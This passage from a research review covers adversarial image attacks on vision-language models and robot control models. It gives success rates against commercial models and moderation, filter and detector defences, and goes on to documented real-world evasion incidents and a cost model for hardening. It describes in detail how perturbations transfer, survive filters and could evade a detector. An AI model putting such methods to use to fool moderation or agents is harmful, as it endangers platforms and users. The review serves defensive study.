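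Encoders also differ in ways that weaken transfer. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that they emphasise different regions of the same image, and that the language model may rely on other regions for its answer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that image jailbreaks, pictures that get a model to produce content it should refuse, transferred between models whose internal representations lined up. The main obstacle to transfer was the projector, the component that converts image features into a form the language model can use.

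Changing a model's description of an image is easier than jailbreaking the model, because the attacker only has to make the picture appear to show something else. It is also easier than steering the model's decisions. The PRAC attack on shopping agents, for example, barely affected the two closed models its developers tried.

### Eleven commercial models

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest tests of this kind in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack, IAU-FOA, uses five open models: three versions of CLIP, the encoder DINOv2 and the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B. It matches features of both small regions and the whole picture, and averages the gradient over copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance.

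Jia and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs, each 224 by 224 pixels, with 1,000 randomly chosen target photographs. The attack ran for 300 steps with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual 8/255, and did not query the commercial models. Each commercial model then described the altered image in at most 25 words, and also described the target image. GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and they counted a rating of at least 0.5 as a success. GPT-4o's instructions defined a rating between 0.5 and 0.7 as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details.

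The table compares attack success rates with those of MPCAttack, the strongest earlier method on average. Jia and colleagues added the last five models in August 2026.

| Model | IAU-FOA | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.9% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.2% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | 72.4% |
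| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

The mean was 75.0% for the first six models and 66.7% for the August models. Newer models were not consistently harder to fool. The GPT-5.6 models were fooled less often than their predecessors, and Claude Opus 5 somewhat less often than Opus 4.8, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was fooled more often than 3.5 Flash.

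The automatic judge does not seem to have inflated these rates by finding similarities where there are none, since one weak older attack succeeded on only 0.1% of pairs under the same procedure. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) also compared a similar automatic judge with people on 300 samples and found 93.7% agreement, though they counted any score of 0.3 or higher as a success.

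Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that M-Attack, an older method, succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 9% of the time, while Jia and colleagues measured 42.5% on the same model despite their stricter threshold. The two groups used different surrogate models and different numbers of images, which may explain the gap.

Success also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. O-Attack's mean success rate on six commercial models was 81.4% at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. Computing one image took about four minutes on a consumer graphics card. A lighter version took under a minute and a half and still succeeded 71.7% of the time at 16/255.

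The small test images probably also helped the attackers. A service has little reason to shrink a 224-by-224-pixel image, so the perturbation was unlikely to lose detail through resizing. Someone who perturbs a 12-megapixel photograph would have to plan for that loss.

### Six filters in front of the models

Jia and colleagues also filtered the altered images before sending them to the first six commercial models. The defences were JPEG compression at quality 75, bit-depth reduction to 16 brightness levels, a 3-by-3-pixel median filter, total-variation denoising (described earlier), and two neural networks, ComDefend and DISCO. ComDefend compresses and reconstructs the image, while DISCO tries to restore its clean pixel values. The table gives mean success over the six models.

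| Defence | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Bit-depth reduction, 4 bits | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| Total-variation denoising | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |
| Mean of the six defences | 42.8% | 49.5% | 68.8% |

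The undefended 85.5% is higher than the 75.0% reported above for the same six models because the filter test used only 100 image pairs per model. Those pairs seem to have been easier to attack than average, since the two older attacks also scored about ten points higher on them than on the full set of 1,000. If the filters removed the same share of successes from the full set, IAU-FOA's average success rate with a filter would be about 60%.

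The attack's optimisation accounted only for changes in brightness and colour balance, not for any of the six filters. A version of IAU-FOA that also accounted for the filter would probably do better. Including the brightness and colour changes seems to make the perturbation more robust in general, as success on the unfiltered images fell from 85.5% to 67.5% without them.

JPEG at the same quality had almost cancelled PRAC, but it weakened IAU-FOA by only five points. The larger budget explains part of the difference. A noise-like pattern that changes pixels by 16 brightness levels shifts each cosine coefficient by about 16, which is at least one rounding step for 21 of the 64 coefficients in the standard's example brightness table at quality 75. The larger budget also undermines bit-depth reduction, because when 16 levels are spaced 17 steps apart, a change of 16 nearly always moves a pixel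 to the next level. The need to transfer may also favour coarser patterns. Nie and colleagues show enlarged perturbations from O-Attack with visible outlines of the target scene, while those from several older attacks look more like noise.

The median filter and the two neural networks did best, but they still let through more than half of the IAU-FOA images. They stopped a larger share of the older attacks. DISCO, for example, removed 53% of M-Attack-v2's successes but only 31% of IAU-FOA's. An operator who chose a filter based on its results against older attacks would therefore overestimate its protection against newer ones. The comparison did not test whether the stronger filters also made the models worse at describing ordinary pictures, and it did not include a diffusion purifier like the one that protected Lin and colleagues' shopping agent.

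### From a wrong description to a wrong decision

An attacker gains something from a wrong description only when a program, or a person other than the uploader, relies on it without looking at the picture. Someone who uploads a picture of a dog will notice if the assistant says it shows a bus.

Content moderation is such a case. Nie and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 pictures of violence, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking scenes, and asked whether each was unsafe. Averaged over the four categories, O-Attack lowered GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models supported their answers with harmless descriptions, such as people walking near a wall. The uploader wants other people to see the picture unchanged, but would hardly mind a faint pattern over it.

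The test covered models answering a moderation question, not a platform's complete system. A platform may also compare uploads with known images, act on user reports or send some cases to human reviewers. But the result is closer to system-level success than changing a caption would be, because the model's answer is the decision the platform wants from it.

O-Attack also affects answers to specific questions about a picture, lowering average accuracy across six commercial models from 60.7% to 16.1%. Longer reasoning did not help. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded on 64% of images when the model answered directly and on 70% when it reasoned at length. This is unsurprising if the encoder has already replaced the picture's content, because any further reasoning is then about the wrong scene.

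Restricting what a model may answer gives partial protection. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates a white-box attack on PaliGemma 2, a small open model. The model was shown a red traffic light and asked "should I stop or go?" Within 20 steps, a perturbation changed its answer from "stop" to "go". The same method also produced "eject", an answer the designer of such a system might never have considered. Software that accepts only "stop" or "go" would block "eject" but would still accept the wrong "go".

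### A patch that stops a robot arm

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and returns commands that move a robot's arm and gripper. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) attacked two open models of this kind, OpenVLA and π₀-FAST, with a patch placed in the camera's view. The patch covers only part of the image, but it can change the pixels there by any amount.

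The DURA attack adds noise to an ordinary picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it. At each denoising step, it changes the picture slightly so that the robot's model is more likely to output a chosen action, such as staying still. The resulting patch looks more natural than the noisy patches of earlier attacks. DURA computes these changes from the model's gradients when it has white-box access. With only black-box access, it estimates them from the actions the model returns for many trial patches.

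Han and colleagues tested the patches in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of manipulation tasks, and counted every task the robot failed to complete as a successful attack. The table shows how often the robot failed.

| Condition | OpenVLA | π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary patch, not optimised | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Black-box attack | 86.0% | 100% |
| White-box attack | 100% | 100% |
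| Attack behind JPEG, quality 10 | 90% | 100% |

An ordinary picture in the same place raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%, so the higher figure is the fairer baseline for the attack. The optimised patches also steered the robot. With the white-box patch, OpenVLA carried out the attacker's chosen action in 82.0% of steps, compared with 25.0% without a patch. Larger patches were more effective. In one group of tasks, a white-box patch had only a modest effect when it covered 1% of the image, but it caused failure in 77% of runs at 2% and in 99% at 5%.

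JPEG compression at quality 10 hardly helped, although it is far stronger than photo services normally apply. Reducing the number of brightness levels or adding noise left the attack's success rate at 98% to 100%. Han and colleagues do not state whether the patches in this test were white-box or black-box. They were probably white-box, since the black-box patches reached only 86.0% on OpenVLA without any defence. The 90% success rate under JPEG may also overstate the attack, because compression this strong could cause some failures by itself. The clean failure rates used for comparison, 23% and 14%, match those for uncompressed images.

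Compression worked much better against the patch in *DRIFT* than against DURA's patches. A likely reason is that DURA's patches are smooth. Han and colleagues found less fine texture in them than in the patches of older attacks, and JPEG preserves smooth areas well.

The simulations are good evidence that these two models depend too heavily on whatever is in view and that simple filters do not correct this, but they don't measure how often real robots would fail. The paper labels some results "physical", including a 79.3% success rate for the black-box attack on OpenVLA, but the label means that the patches were computed on a model trained with recordings of real robots. The failure rates without a patch are identical to the simulated ones in all four task groups, so these results apparently come from the simulator too.

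Han and colleagues tested one real robot, a Franka arm that had to put a slice of bread into a basket. When they placed a printed patch in the camera's view, the arm stopped. It resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. This is convincing evidence that the patch caused the stops, but the test covered only one task with one fixed camera, and the paper gives no success rate. NVIDIA found its simple patches so sensitive to position, light and camera noise that they were unlikely to work as stickers, and recommends optimising over random movements and lighting to make them more robust. DURA optimises over many camera frames and instructions, which may be why its patch still worked when printed.

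The harm depends on what the arm is doing. An arm that freezes over a breadbasket wastes time, but one that keeps moving forward could hit a person or break something. A controller that limits speed and force without using the camera would reduce that danger whatever the model outputs. An alarm that sounds when the arm stops making progress would detect a frozen arm.

### Limiting and monitoring queries

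A provider can look for attacks across all the requests its customers send, while an image filter checks each image separately. Attacks that learn from a model's replies need many similar requests. ECLIPSE typically needed thousands per image, and DURA's black-box version used 100 rounds of 2,048 queries, or about 205,000 for one patch. With only 128 queries per round, DURA's success rate fell from 100% to 49%. Limiting queries, or flagging accounts that send thousands of nearly identical images, should make such attacks slower and riskier. Neither measure would protect a robot model that anyone can download, because the attacker can send all the queries to a private copy.

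Transfer attacks leave much less to monitor. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack, VISTA, first covers parts of an image and records how a model's descriptions change, to find where a perturbation would have the most effect. One version queries the commercial model for this step, 121 times per image. The other queries an open model and never contacts the target beforehand. The table compares the two versions' success rates at 16/255, using the looser threshold of 0.3.

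| Target | 121 queries to the target | No queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 64% |

A provider that blocked all preparatory queries would therefore have lowered success by only four to six points. With 100 image pairs per model, differences of this size could be due to chance. IAU-FOA and O-Attack also needed no queries. An attacker may still want to test a finished image, but that takes a single request that looks like any other.

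Monitoring could still make other defences last longer. An attacker needs dozens or hundreds of queries to work out how a service resizes images, and repeated attempts also help against a randomised purifier. A provider that notices either pattern can keep its preprocessing secret for longer or limit the retries.

### Detecting suspicious images

A detector can use the fragility of many perturbations even where a filter fails to remove them. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, make ten altered copies of each incoming image by cropping, masking pixels, blurring and JPEG compression. They pass the original and the copies through the model's own image encoder and compute the average similarity

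(1/10) Σₖ sim(E(x), E(Tₖ(x))),

where Tₖ is the k-th alteration. Ordinary images keep nearly the same features, while attacked images tend to change more. The threshold lets about 95% of ordinary images through, and setting it requires no examples of attacks.

For the remaining images, the vision-language model describes the original and every copy. If the descriptions differ too much, a separate language model combines the details that most of them share into one answer. A false alarm therefore delays the answer, but the system does not reject the picture.

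Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD against three attacks on three small open models. It detected 99.1% to 99.9% of attacked images on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, and 91.2% to 98.7% on Qwen3-VL. Most of the attacked images it missed had barely changed the model's description. It wrongly flagged 4.0% to 7.0% of ordinary images.

The combined answers were also nearly as good as normal ones. Measured by similarity to descriptions written by people, LLaVA's descriptions scored 0.722 on ordinary images and 0.360 under M-Attack, and VALD raised the second score to 0.673. The time to describe an ordinary image rose from 1.8 to 1.9 seconds if it passed the first check, while an image that went through every stage took 22.9 seconds.

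When attacks are rare, most alarms are false. When 5% of images were attacked, about 57% of VALD's alarms were correct, but if one image in 1,000 were an attack, a detector that flags 4% of ordinary images would raise about 40 false alarms for each real one. That many would overwhelm human reviewers, but VALD handles its alarms automatically, and the average time per image would rise only from 1.8 to about 2.8 seconds.

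These tests did not include an attack designed to evade VALD, but one result suggests how such an attack might work. M-Attack uses random crops during optimisation, and when Kadvil and colleagues used crops as the only alteration, the score under M-Attack stayed at 0.359, no better than with no defence. Blur alone raised it to 0.707. An attacker who optimised over all four alterations while keeping the features stable might get past both stages. IAU-FOA succeeded despite JPEG and other filters, which suggests that such perturbations may exist, although no one in these studies tested it against VALD.

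The larger commercial models may also behave differently from the small ones in this test. Outsiders cannot tell from a model's replies whether an attack failed because of the provider's preprocessing, a detector or the model itself. To find out, they would need the provider to disclose how it resizes and compresses images, which attacks and budgets it tested, and how often its detector flags ordinary pictures.

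### Confirming actions

An agent can be required to get a person's approval before it pays, sends or deletes something. This safeguard does not depend on recognising the attack, and it would also cover image-scaling attacks. NVIDIA likewise recommends that developers consider not only the model but also the checks on its inputs and outputs, and separate safety controls.

Approval works only if the person can see what the model got wrong. A moderator who reads "people walking near a wall" and clicks "approve" has checked only the model's description, not the picture. If the description is wrong, showing the original image would expose the error. A shopper approving an agent's purchase would need to see the product and price from the shop's own records, since the agent's summary could contain the same mistake as its choice. Even then, the shopper might approve a poor choice among five similar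 products and never notice that an altered photo had influenced it.

Frequent approval requests would also remove much of the reason for using an agent, and people who approve dozens of harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests. Confirmation therefore suits rare actions that are hard to undo. A robot arm makes too many small movements in a single task for someone to confirm each one, so it needs limits that apply without anyone watching.

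## Attacks recorded outside the laboratory

Criminals regularly get images past automated checks. In the documented cases they used stolen photographs, disguises, deepfakes and crude edits such as blurring, and no one has shown that any of them computed a perturbation to fool a model. Researchers have used such perturbations to fool production cars and commercial vision-language models. Either few criminals have wanted the technique or those who use it go unnoticed, and the public evidence only partly settles which explanation is right.

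### Incidents and exercises

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS labels each case either an incident or, if the attack was by researchers or a company's own testers, an exercise. PromptRiskDB's *Evade AI Model*, a May 2026 copy of the ATLAS entry on deceiving models through their inputs, lists 12 exercises and five incidents. One incident is a malware prototype containing text meant to deceive AI scanners. The text did not work on the models that the security company Check Point tried. The other four incidents involve images.

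| Incident | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tax fraud in China, from 2018 | Stolen face photographs turned into videos | $77 million collected |
| Unemployment claims in California, 2020–2021 | Forged driving licences, and selfies in matching wigs | At least $3.4 million paid out |
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Altered company logos | One model fooled, but other parts of the detector flagged the pages |
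| ProKYC, 2024 | Deepfake identity documents and selfie videos, made with a tool sold to criminals | No losses listed |

In the Californian case, the face-matching software was arguably right, because the forged licence and the selfie both showed the fraudster in the same wig. The check on the licence failed to detect the forgery. In the tax fraud, the videos showed the faces of the people whose identities the fraudsters had stolen, and the system wrongly accepted a doctored recording as a live camera image. A model immune to adversarial examples would probably have accepted the images in both cases, and compressing or blurring them would not have exposed either fraud.

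MITRE's terms make it easy to miscount such cases. The definition of *Evade AI Model* in MITRE D3FEND covers both specially crafted data and deepfakes, although a good deepfake also fools people. A MITRE fact sheet calls the tax fraud an "adversarial attack" on face recognition. Anyone adding up losses from adversarial attacks could therefore attribute $77 million to adversarial examples, even though the fraudsters used animated photographs.

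Some exercises used optimised image perturbations. MITRE's testers computed a pattern on a surrogate model, printed it and made a commercial face identification service return a wrong identity they had chosen. A Microsoft team used an automated process to alter an image repeatedly until a new company product misclassified it. Other exercises used simpler methods. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) describes how the biometrics company iProov, in a test environment with no victim, used a face swap and software that imitates a phone's camera to pass a mobile identity check under a false name.

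ATLAS uses the same label for tests on live products and laboratory demonstrations. In one exercise, the security company Palo Alto Networks evaded a malware-traffic detector that it had built to resemble its production model. The 17 cases don't include any of the tests on production cars described earlier. ATLAS is useful for learning what methods exist, but not for counting attacks.

The AI Incident Database is another catalogue, which collects reports of harm and failure involving AI. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched it in August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. This search finds only reports that contain those terms, which a journalist writing about a man in a wig probably would not use.

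### Phishing pages that puzzled a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues then looked for attacks in the logs of a commercial phishing detector, provided by a security company they do not name. The detector uses several image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs. Among pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites, it gave uncertain results for 9,174, which it passed to human analysts.

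Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these screenshots, until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the rest had confused the detector only because they looked unlike its training data, for instance by showing a company's new logo.

The 100 pages relied on simple tricks, often more than one. The company's name appeared in an unusual style on 25 pages, the logo was blurry on 23, and 20 used cropping. Sixteen left out the company's name. A few pages misspelled words that a detector might search for, such as "Password" written as "Passwrd". Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

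Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that these attackers probably did not compute gradients, but they admit that they cannot prove it. They also examined only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. The detector would have classified a fully successful adversarial example as harmless with high confidence, so the analysts would never have seen it. The study is therefore good evidence about attacks that partly worked, but much weaker evidence about attacks that worked completely.

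Their two other case studies help explain why attackers might prefer simple methods. At Facebook, a spammer's picture has to pass checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before a content classifier makes the final decision. Someone whose post disappears usually cannot tell which check caught it, and the same picture may get a different response next time. Query attacks need many consistent replies, so they are poorly suited to this system. A transfer attack avoids that problem, but the attacker still needs an account that looks genuine.

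The third case was a 2021 competition in which contestants edited the code of ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. The winning team of two used the fewest queries but finished only on the last of the 42 days, while a contestant working alone finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The winners had planned to build copies of the detectors, but decided this would take too many queries and relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out this kind of labour.

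### Altered images in illicit advertising

The largest search for evasive images covered two Chinese platforms that ban pornography, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo. Advertisers for illicit apps and websites post it anyway, altering the images to get past automatic checks. For *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues collected 4,042,698 images from the two platforms in 2018 and identified 4,353 such advertisements.

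Their tool, Malèna, used the fact that an advertisement has to leave something recognisable. It first looked for contact details, such as a web address or QR code, and then examined each person in the picture separately. It counted an image only if at least one of four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, had missed it. The table shows how the advertisers altered the images, many of which combined several techniques.

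| Technique | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Overlaid texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlapping pictures | 1.0% |

With these crude changes, 35.6% of the images got past all four detectors, and the best detector, Yahoo's, caught only 39.7%. The detectors would have done better on altered pornography in general, since Malèna left out every image that all four had caught. Noise and blur, which defenders add to disrupt perturbations, help the attacker here. A median filter might remove some of the noise, but no filter can restore the part of an image hidden by a sticker.

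Yuan and colleagues also searched the 4,353 images for adversarial examples in the narrower sense, with nearly invisible changes that got past all four detectors. They found none. To check whether Malèna could have missed such images, they made 200 with the Carlini–Wagner attack against Yahoo's detector. Yahoo's model classified all 200 as harmless, while Malèna detected 196. Their search result is therefore stronger evidence than an absence of reports, because Malèna could detect such images, at least when the attacker had targeted a different model.

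The advertisers relied on volume instead. In the largest campaign, 1,314 accounts spread 1,325 images, 1,238 of which were variants of a single picture. Someone who can easily make a thousand variants and can accept losing most of them has little need for one that is certain to get through.

### A deployed system seen from inside

Outsiders see only the attacks that leave traces, but Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed systems with millions of users while working at Microsoft Research. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), they concluded that much simpler attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. Ivan Evtimov had earlier helped design the stickers that made a classifier misread stop signs, so he had no obvious reason to play down adversarial examples. The paper does not name the product or give success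 rates, so readers have to rely on the team's judgement.

The weaknesses that Evtimov and colleagues found were often in the code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, later models received data they were not built to handle. Even attackers who knew all the software and every parameter seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so Evtimov and colleagues recommend that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs. They also found that physical attacks on video had inconsistent effects from frame to frame, and suggest treating that inconsistency as a warning sign.

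They found that replacing a model was slow because other software depended on the form of its outputs, so known weaknesses stayed open for a long time. Updating a set of defences placed around the model was quicker. This favours preprocessing, since a filter that attackers will eventually defeat may still be worth having if the operator can change it within days.

Developers elsewhere seemed less concerned in several surveys from 2020 to 2022 that Apruzzese and colleagues review. When Kumar and colleagues asked 28 companies about attacks on machine learning in 2020, most did not know how to respond, and they worried mainly about attackers tampering with training data. Two years later, Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and they generally asked why they should bother. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that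 this kind of attack did not deserve priority because plenty of more common ones already got past detection.

Practitioners may give a threat low priority because they looked for it and found little, or because they never looked. The answer from the companies in Kumar's survey suggests that many had not looked. All these surveys also predate the AI agents that now browse, shop and send messages for their users.

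### The argument from silence

Researchers have known how to fool neural networks since 2013. A lack of publicly known criminal attacks since then would show that the danger is not serious only if victims would notice and report such attacks, and if the attacks had already been worth the effort for criminals.

Whether victims notice an attack depends on the harm. When a moderation model approves a banned picture, the platform has no reason to check it again unless a user complains. Fraud leaves money missing from somebody's accounts, which helps explain why the catalogue of incidents contains so much of it. But an investigator who traces a loss to a model's wrong answer may still take it for an ordinary mistake. Few would think to test the image for a perturbation, and the phishing study shows how hard it is to work out afterwards how an attacker made one.

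Companies may also not report successful attacks, because disclosure is embarrassing and may attract imitators. Even published research does not name the phishing detector or the Microsoft product, and Evtimov and colleagues found that designers preferred to keep their systems obscure. In 2020 they called for a shared database of model failures, similar to the CVE list of known software vulnerabilities. ATLAS and the AI Incident Database partly serve this purpose, but they can include only what somebody has chosen to make public, so they can't be used to count the attacks that companies have detected and not disclosed.

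The assumption that attacks would already have been profitable has weakened the most. For most of the past decade, few image classifiers controlled anything that an outsider could turn into money. An agent with a payment card or access to somebody's email does, as the tests by Seip and Hein and by Trail of Bits showed. Attacks also take less effort now, since some need no queries to the target and AI agents can write part of the code. The absence of such crimes before 2022 is therefore weak evidence about the years after 2026. The changed incentives are a reason to expect attacks, but they are not evidence that attacks have begun. None of the five incidents in the ATLAS list involves an agent deceived by an image.

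### Cheaper ways to the same end

Even when an attack would benefit a criminal, there may be an easier way to get the same result. Gilmer and colleagues examined the scenarios that researchers commonly used to justify their work and found a simpler method for nearly all of them. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model, at any distance and in any light. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines can spray the number plate with a coating sold to overexpose photographs. An adversarial plate would only make the software misread the number and send the picture to a person for review. At a guarded entrance, a good disguise is better than patterned glasses because it deceives the guard as well as the camera.

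Crude changes can also fool models hardened against subtle ones. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across handwritten digits and submitted them to the best-defended digit classifier of the time. For half the digits, the classifier made an error within six attempts.

In 2018 they could not find a convincing case in which an attacker needed a change that nobody could see. They did accept that subtlety can be useful, because it makes an attack easier to deny and may delay its discovery. The shopping agent comes closer to requiring an invisible change than anything they discussed, because human customers see the seller's photo too. The illicit advertisers also have some reason to prefer subtle changes, since their customers would presumably rather see the original pictures, but they put up with noise and stickers because detectors let enough of those pictures through. If detectors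 learn to catch the crude versions, perturbations that leave the picture looking intact become more attractive.

Berlin's account suggests why this has not happened sooner. In his view, computing an adversarial example takes little work compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks without a recognisable signature. Coding agents have made that kind of ordinary software engineering much easier, so criminals may move beyond simple tricks sooner than they would have in 2022.

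### Counting attacks

Crude alterations have been counted in a few places. On Tieba and Weibo, Yuan and colleagues found about one altered advertisement per 930 images. The images came from the busiest forums and from comments under popular accounts, where spammers gather, so the share across either platform as a whole was probably lower. The count is also uncertain. In a trial on 500 images, their detector, Malèna, wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 ordinary ones, and at that rate it would have raised some 340,000 false alarms in the full collection. Either the trial images were unusually difficult or people removed most of the false alarms by hand.

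A smaller search of Twitter found six such images among 80,000, or about one in 13,000. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to China's stricter censorship, which gives advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures. The rate on one platform is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another with different rules. The rate may also change on the same platform within a year, because three campaigns produced 56% of all the images, and the arrest of one gang could have cut the figure sharply.

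The small number of campaigns also limits what can be inferred from finding no optimised perturbations in 4,353 images, because an advertiser chooses a method for a whole campaign rather than for each image. Yuan and colleagues identified 19 campaigns with more than ten images each. If these were a random sample of all such campaigns, finding no optimised perturbations in them would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 15% of such campaigns using them.

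In the record up to 2022, crude tricks are therefore far more common than optimised perturbations, but the record does not provide a rate that an operator could use in a risk calculation. ATLAS lists cases but not the number of attempts behind them, and the phishing study left out every page that the detector had confidently accepted. A platform could find some of the missing attacks by having people, or an unrelated detector, re-examine a random sample of the images its model has accepted.

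## Estimating the risk and the value of a defence

A defence is worth installing if it prevents more harm than it causes, counting its running costs as harm. That comparison requires an attack rate, which nobody has published for optimised perturbations, and several other numbers that are almost as hard to find. A formula is still useful without them, because readers can use it to calculate how common or how harmful attacks would have to be to justify the defence.

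### The case against hardening every model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should put accuracy first and not build hardened models. They define risk as the probability of an attack times its cost, and compare an ordinary model with a hardened one using five quantities:

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy.
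- z is the accuracy that hardening costs on ordinary inputs.
- p is the share of all inputs that are attacks.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error.
- cₐ is the cost of an error on an attacked input.

They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that attacks have no effect on the hardened one, which gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. The two models then cost the same when

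cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐ·p = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐ·p(1 − A + z).

Collecting the terms gives

cₐ·p(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z.

The left side is the attack damage that hardening prevents, and the right side is the damage from the extra ordinary errors it causes. (The paper's simplified equation omits a factor of z in one term, but its later results agree with the version here.) If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition simplifies to z = A·p. For a model with 95% accuracy and an attack share of 1%, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points, so the hardened model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

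Real hardened models lose far more accuracy than that. The hardened ImageNet models that Bunzel examined averaged 73.1% accuracy, 8.5 points below undefended models of the same design. By this formula, more than one input in ten would have to be an attack before hardening improved overall accuracy. Both assumptions about attack success favour hardening, so the true threshold is higher.

The assumption of equal costs, by contrast, can understate the value of a defence, and Raff and colleagues doubt it themselves. If a bank's model wrongly approves a loan for an ordinary customer, the customer may still repay it, or a court may force them to. A fraudster will have moved the money out of reach, so the loss could be many times larger. If an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, a defence for Bunzel's models becomes worthwhile when about 0.12% of inputs are attacks, rather than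 about 10%.

Hardening also costs money up front. Raff and colleagues put the computing needed at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training. If D is this extra cost divided by the number of inputs the model will process, and both kinds of error cost the same amount c, hardening pays when

c > D/(A·p − z).

Suppose hardening costs $100,000 and the model will process 10 million images, so D is one cent. With A at 95%, p at 1% and z at half a percentage point, hardening is worthwhile only if each error costs more than $2.22. If z is larger than A·p, hardening isn't worthwhile at any cost per error.

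Raff and colleagues' equation implies that hardening helps most when the ordinary model is most accurate, because an attack does damage only on inputs the model would otherwise have got right. But they also write that hardening helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate.

### Which attacks they consider realistic

Raff and colleagues then rate three kinds of attack at three levels of attacker knowledge. The attacks are poisoning (tampering with training data), inversion and stealing (extracting the training data or copying the model), and evasion (which covers adversarial examples).

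| Attack | Sees only the model's answers | Has partial knowledge | Has full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and stealing | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic, p low | Realistic, p medium | Impractical, p near zero |

"Solvable" means that other tools already deal with the attack, and "impractical" means that getting the necessary information would cost the attacker too much. The ratings apply to an average company. They are based on the scenarios and on the judgement of Raff and colleagues, not on measured frequencies, so "low" and "medium" cannot be used in the formula.

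The rating for full knowledge looks out of date for many products. It assumes the attacker must first break into the company, and that an intruder would have easier options. Someone who wants to falsify a cancer diagnosis could alter the medical record instead of the scan. But a company that builds its shopping agent on an open-weight model has already given outsiders most of what they need. Raff and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. The best attack on commercial vision-language models in 2026 exceeded that rate on all eleven models without querying them, although it used a fairly large perturbation budget.

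### Eight cases and three exceptions

To check their ratings, Raff and colleagues reviewed eight well-documented cases, most from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. They left out cases that had no independent account or relied on human effort alone, and added some well-known research attacks described as practical. For each case they asked whether the attacker had an easier route, whether the attack would have achieved anything, and whether a measure outside machine learning would have stopped it.

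They see hardened models as part of the answer in only two of the eight. In one, researchers found strings of text that made Cylance's antivirus software accept malicious files. Anyone could install the product and study it, so the company could not keep the model away from attackers. In the other, a face recognition company left its code and training data open to the internet through a badly configured server. A hardened model would have been a second line of defence there, after ordinary security had failed.

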